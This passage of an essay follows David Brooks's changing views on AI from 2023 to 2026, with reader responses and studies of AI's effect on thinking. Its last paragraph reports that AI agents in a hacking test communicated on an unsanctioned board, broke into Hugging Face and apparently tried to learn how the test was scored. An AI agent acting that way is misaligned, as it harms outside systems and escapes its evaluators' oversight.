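The alarmed experts also should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Hofstadter told Kim that he had seen an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies these systems, said that part of him regretted his life's work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hofstadter's long-standing friend and co-author, later said he was "very distressed" too, according to an excerpt that Gwern posted. Melanie Mitchell had heard Hofstadter's fears directly from him for years without coming to share them. In a November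 2022 podcast, she said she did not expect human-level intelligence to be so easy to achieve, and Gwern links to a later article in Science in which she still doubted that language models were intelligent. Newsletters don't cover experts who keep their opinions. If Brooks had also called Mitchell, he would have heard the opposing view from an equally qualified expert.

Still, Brooks was right to shift his position. He had counted Hofstadter's 2018 essay as support for his view, and he had to give up at least that support once Hofstadter changed his mind. Gwern publicised the interview for a similar reason, because many people had treated Hofstadter as a trustworthy authority while he was dismissing the technology. Brooks also relayed Hofstadter's argument, which readers could judge without trusting anybody. Hofstadter was one expert, and his argument was serious but missing a step, so it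 seems about right that Brooks lost much of his fervour without being converted.

In a 2025 letter that Marcus published, Hofstadter warned a correspondent about "the power of the Eliza effect on intelligent humans", meaning the tendency to read understanding into a program's fluent text. By the same rule, this warning should have moved Brooks partly back toward reassurance, but he had already returned to it without Hofstadter's help in a 2024 column headed *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't*.

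### Readers

Few responses to the July column are on record. There seem to be no published letters to the Times about it and no reply from an AI researcher. Most people who wrote about it were more interested in Hofstadter or in Brooks's politics than in the disagreement between the two men.

Some readers took the headline for Brooks's own forecast. A week after the column, Joel Kotkin and Samuel Abrams wrote in RealClearInvestigations that Brooks had "fretted" that human beings would soon be eclipsed by AI, and they quoted Hofstadter's words as if they were Brooks's. "Fretted" is fair, because Brooks plainly was worried. But the misattribution matters because their essay is about a loss of faith in humanity, which they call anti-humanism, and they use the quotation and an older Brooks article about the nuclear family to present him as an example of it. Brooks had in fact ended the column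 by trying to protect something in people that he considers sacred.

The blogger driftglass, a long-standing critic of Brooks, published *Robot Wars!* (2023) the day after the column. The post jokes that an algorithm already writes Brooks's columns and is now worried about its job. It "translates" Brooks's claim that AI lacks tacit knowledge into a point about Brooks's support for the Iraq war. The post is worthless as a reply to his argument because it never addresses whether machines think. It does undercut the February column, though perhaps by accident. Brooks had blamed the blandness of AI prose on the absence of a person behind it, but driftglass found a living columnist so predictable that a machine might as well have written his columns. One commenter asked a more serious question, whether Brooks would join the striking Hollywood writers and actors if the free market replaced him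 with AI. Brooks had treated replacement almost entirely as a threat to human self-understanding and had written very little about wages.

A former graduate student of Hofstadter's started *Douglas Hofstadter has changed his mind about A.I*, a thread on the Peaceful Science forum. He recalled that nearly half a century earlier Hofstadter had been "very unenthusiastic" about AI and would say that it just didn't interest him. Memories that old are unreliable in detail, but this one supports Brooks's sense that something surprising had happened. Only two people replied. One was "underwhelmed" and said that AI tools were getting very good at what they do without being on the way to consciousness. That is a fair objection only to the last step of Hofstadter's argument. The other could not read the column, but observed that people had predicted disaster from new technologies before. Brooks had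 reasoned in much the same way in his opening paragraphs, before describing the podcast.

The LessWrong thread is much longer and better informed, though Brooks is a minor part of it. Gwern copied most of the column into the comments but started at the newsletter headline, so anyone who read only that version missed Brooks's account of the limitationist view and the forecasts he attached to it. Several commenters were moved by Hofstadter's distress, and one found it "morbidly gratifying" to watch other people come to share fears he had held for a year.

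The most useful criticism in the thread is that Hofstadter had over-corrected. The commentator wrote that he had been wrong to think human-level AI was far away, but that transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, could not get there without ideas from cognitive science. These included the strange loops that Hofstadter had spent his life on, and he was "throwing his hands up" just when his work was most needed. Brooks could have used this argument, since it gives a definite reason to expect the machines to fall short. But it is a claim about performance, so a transformer that reached human level without such additions would refute it, a risk Brooks avoided by appealing to lived experience.

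## 2024 to 2026: back to reassurance, then a larger concession

A year after calling Hofstadter, Brooks was an optimist again. In *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't* (New York Times, 31 July 2024), he doubted that AI would be as powerful as many of its evangelists think, or that it would "ever" be able to replace people. He thought it would be a useful tool that might leave people "free to be more human".

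Most of his reasons concerned the human mind. He quoted the Canadian scholar Michael Ignatieff, who had written in the journal Liberties that human thought is "a distinctively, incorrigibly human activity", part conscious and part unconscious, rather than processing or computation. Neuroscientists had told Brooks that building a machine to think like a person would be a neat trick, "because we don't know how people think". In July 2023 he had imagined a technologist whispering that the mind is neural nets all the way down and had no reply, but now he called "algorithms all the way down" an "impoverished view".

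Ignatieff's sentence states that view without arguing for it. The neuroscientists' ignorance doesn't support either side, because nobody can rule out that thinking is computation while how people think is unknown. A machine also doesn't have to work like a mind to match one. A pocket calculator gets the right answer in long division by a very different method from a schoolchild's.

Brooks's testable claims came from Angus Fletcher, a scholar at Ohio State University. On a podcast about a year earlier, Fletcher had argued that AI handles correlations but struggles with cause and effect, has not mastered narrative and understands time poorly. Brooks used these faults of the systems then available to support a forecast with no end date, much as he had used GPT-3's faults in February 2023.

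### Ahlqvist's objection

In *Critique of ‘Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn’t’ by David Brooks*, a LessWrong post, Axel Ahlqvist argues that Brooks names no testable ability that AI will never have. Fletcher's examples come closest, but Brooks does not call them permanent. Ahlqvist observes that most of the things Brooks says AI lacks, such as consciousness, self-awareness and emotions, concern subjective experience. A machine could lack them all and still take somebody's job, because "you are paid for your output and not your experiences".

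Ahlqvist also argues that AI can match people in principle. Evolution produced human intelligence, so AI could fall short forever only if evolution did something science can never copy. With enough computing power, people could simulate a brain or evolution itself, and if intelligence requires living tissue, they could build AI from that. This is a strong argument against the claim that AI will never match people, but it is no reason to expect such a machine within anyone's lifetime, since simulating a brain might take more computing power than people will have for centuries.

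His argument about self-awareness is weaker. He thinks ChatGPT-4o shows self-awareness by accurately answering the question "What are you?", and he compares this with the mirror test, in which an elephant has to find a mark on its own body. But nobody tells the elephant about the mark, while a chatbot can repeat a description its makers supplied.

Many readers downvoted the post, and Ahlqvist asked why. One replied that he was preaching to the choir about "some random guy who's wrong in kinda boring ways". Another called the column "extruded journalism product". Nobody in the thread defended Brooks's argument, but a third reader thought he was worth answering because his opinion "will become the opinion of many of his readers".

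### July 2025: a danger to students

A year later Brooks was more worried about what AI does to the people who use it. In *Junk food for the mind*, a Times column that the Spokesman-Review reprinted, he warned of a "malevolent seduction: excellence without effort". His evidence was an experiment led by Nataliya Kosmyna of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The researchers asked 54 people to write essays, some with ChatGPT, some with a search engine and some with neither. They used EEG headsets, which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to estimate how strongly activity in different regions was connected. Compared with the people who wrote unaided, the search-engine group had 34% to 48% lower connectivity, and the ChatGPT group had up to 55% lower connectivity. The ChatGPT essays contained more names, dates and definitions, but they were more alike. About 83% of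 the people who used ChatGPT had difficulty quoting from their own essays, and fewer of them felt the work was fully theirs.

Brooks told his readers that the sample was very small and that the study had not been peer reviewed. He then went well beyond its findings, writing that neurons that fire together wire together, so thinking hard strengthens the mind and using a bot diminishes it. Low connectivity during a task may only mean that the tool is doing the work, and people who let a chatbot write their sentences will struggle to quote them. To show lasting harm, the researchers needed to take the tool away. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that when they did so in a last session, the former ChatGPT users remained less engaged, but only 18 participants were left by then.

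In a *Comment on* the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) congratulated the researchers but argued that the results "could be interpreted more conservatively". *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own use of AI, still described the study as a preprint in September 2026. It also cites a much larger analysis, of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Other things changed in those years, but the analysis supports Brooks's worry better than the brain recordings do, because it measures what students could do without help.

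On 22 July 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *David Brooks on Audacity, AI, and the American Psyche (Live at 92NY)*, Brooks told Tyler Cowen that he was "unthreatened" by AI because it has no understanding, judgment, emotion or motivation. But he also said that an astrophysicist and eight senior colleagues had worked on a problem for months, and AI solved it in a couple of hours with a little extra prompting. He found AI "pathetic" on culture and psychology, his own subjects, because it repeated material about love from random websites. He got somewhat better answers by asking what a particular psychologist, such as Jean Piaget, would say, but still thought it "basically useless" for his research.

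Cowen asked how good a column OpenAI's o3 model could write in Brooks's style if Claude then improved the prose. Brooks said he had been "too afraid to do it because I might be impressed" and was not going to try. He added that AI couldn't predict an idea he had not had yet. That is a strange standard, since readers would care whether the AI's idea was good, not whether Brooks was about to have it. He was honest about his fear, but it makes "unthreatened" hard to take at face value.

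### June 2026: "much smarter than us"

By the end of January 2026 Brooks had left the Times to become a staff writer and video podcast host at the Atlantic. Chris Lehmann's hostile piece for the Nation, *The Smug and Vacuous David Brooks Is Perfect for “The Atlantic”* (2026), appeared under a line that called Brooks "a one-man cottage industry of lazy cultural stereotyping". Brooks's main essay on AI that year, "The People Who Will Thrive in the AI Age", does divide people into types, based on what psychologists call need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys thinking hard.

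People with little of it, his "Productive Passengers", will let AI think for them and get more done while their abilities decline. "Reluctant Optimizers" will resolve not to do this but slip into it anyway. "Mental Marathoners" will use AI to stretch themselves, for the same reason people run 26 miles when they could drive. Political Wire's 28 June post *The People Who Will Thrive in the AI Age* (2026) quoted his guiding principle: "When intelligence is plentiful, volition is valuable."

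In 2024 Brooks had thought AI might make the world more equal, because studies found that it helped weaker workers more than strong ones. Now he feared a "mental underclass" and a society divided into something like two species. Both could happen, because the studies measured what people produce with AI, while he was now writing about what they can do without it.

His evidence for that decline is uneven. He cited the MIT study again without the caveats he had given in 2025. He also wrote that people's brain connectivity falls by as much as 55% when they use ChatGPT, but the figure compares separate groups, not the same people with and without it. The medical evidence is more worrying. Doctors found precancerous lesions in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22.4% when they later worked without it. Brooks also cited an experiment led by Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon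 University, in which people who lost access to AI after about ten minutes did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Those ten minutes seem to have reduced how much effort people were willing to make, though they can hardly have damaged anybody's mind.

Near the end of the essay, Brooks makes his largest concession. He writes that many people used to believe reason and intelligence define humanity, but "soon there will be entities that are much smarter than us", so intelligence cannot be what defines it. In July 2023 he had said only that "perhaps" a machine's intelligence was superior in some ways. This time he states the forecast without hedging or defending it.

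Brooks now accepted Hofstadter's prediction of eclipse as far as intelligence goes, but not the conclusion that humanity would matter much less, because he now saw people as defined by their drives and aspirations. He writes that AI cannot "hunger for things". It has no biological needs and no self, so there is no past person it used to be and no future person it wishes to become. He grants that reinforcement learning, which trains models to favor some outputs over others, gives them something like rewards, but he considers this a thin layer on systems that are "overwhelmingly about predicting, not desiring".

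Brooks needs a new definition only because he still assumes, as he did in 2014, that whatever defines humanity must be something machines can't do. Without that assumption, a smarter machine would not diminish human intelligence.

Hunger is an odd choice as a defining human trait, because animals have it too, including the cockroaches to which Hofstadter compared humanity's future position. Brooks's argument therefore depends mostly on aspiration, which requires a picture of the person one might become. Common Reader's *Will Imagination be the Key to Thriving in the Age of AI?* makes a related point in a friendly reply to Brooks: "Motivation relies on imagination." It recommends reading novelists from Swift to Henry James to develop imagination. But language models can already write possible futures for a character, so Brooks is safer basing his case on wanting a future than on imagining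 one.

A more serious difficulty comes from an experiment Brooks reports in the essay, in which people used AI for one task and then did another without it. Their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. If desire makes people human and AI weakens it, people could lose what defines them even if no machine ever acquires desire. By September the Atlantic had published another of his essays, headlined "AI Is Already Making Us Less Human".

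Most replies to the June essay treated it as advice about how to live. The Russell Moore Show's *Do you have what it takes to thrive* (2026), a Christian podcast, presented it as a guide to what kind of person to be, whatever happens with AI. Belshaw, in *Need for cognition*, thought Brooks had a point but found the typology "a little twee" and the fear of a mental underclass "overblown", and was surprised that he never mentioned neurodiversity. Rossi (2026), in *Mental marathoners*, loved the essay but objected that Brooks treats the hunger for thinking as innate. This objection is only half fair, because Brooks says later in the essay that willpower is "extremely sensitive to context" and asks schools to cultivate it. Rossi's example of chess and Go is a better challenge to the gloomier passages, because machines overtook people at both games long ago and players have improved a great deal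 by studying how the machines play.

### The forecasts of 2024 against the results of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In 2024 Brooks had not named a level of power that AI would fail to reach, so no single result can strictly refute him. But his examples of what AI was already doing for people were fund-raising requests, marketing pamphlets and utilitarian emails, and helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes a far more powerful tool. Brooks also passed on a forecast from the investor Peter Thiel that has aged better. Thiel expected AI to be worse for "math people" than for "word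 people", because it was improving faster at mathematics.

Brooks had also called AI "more powerful than us in some ways, but narrower", and the proof is consistent with that. A test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), is too. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. A computer can check every step of a proof, whereas a researcher looking for a new method has to judge which ideas are worth an expensive experiment. AI was still uneven in 2026, but that lends little support to the word "ever".

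The evidence on whether AI will replace people is mixed. Brooks began the June essay by noting that AI did not seem to be taking people's jobs, and cited data on more than 10,000 workers whose time on email and messaging more than doubled after they adopted it. Data on workers leave out people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Many of them would have been students in February 2023, when Brooks told students which skills would keep them ahead of machines. Partnerships with AI can also shift. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann Hypothesis proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*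 (November 2026).

None of this shows whether Claude feels anything, and Brooks can still deny that AI has consciousness, emotions or moral sentiments, no matter how many theorems it proves. Agency, which he also said in 2024 that AI lacks, is harder to deny. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. That may not be hunger in Brooks's sense, since the agents have no bodies and perhaps no selves, but they pursued a goal together and broke into another company's systems to reach it.
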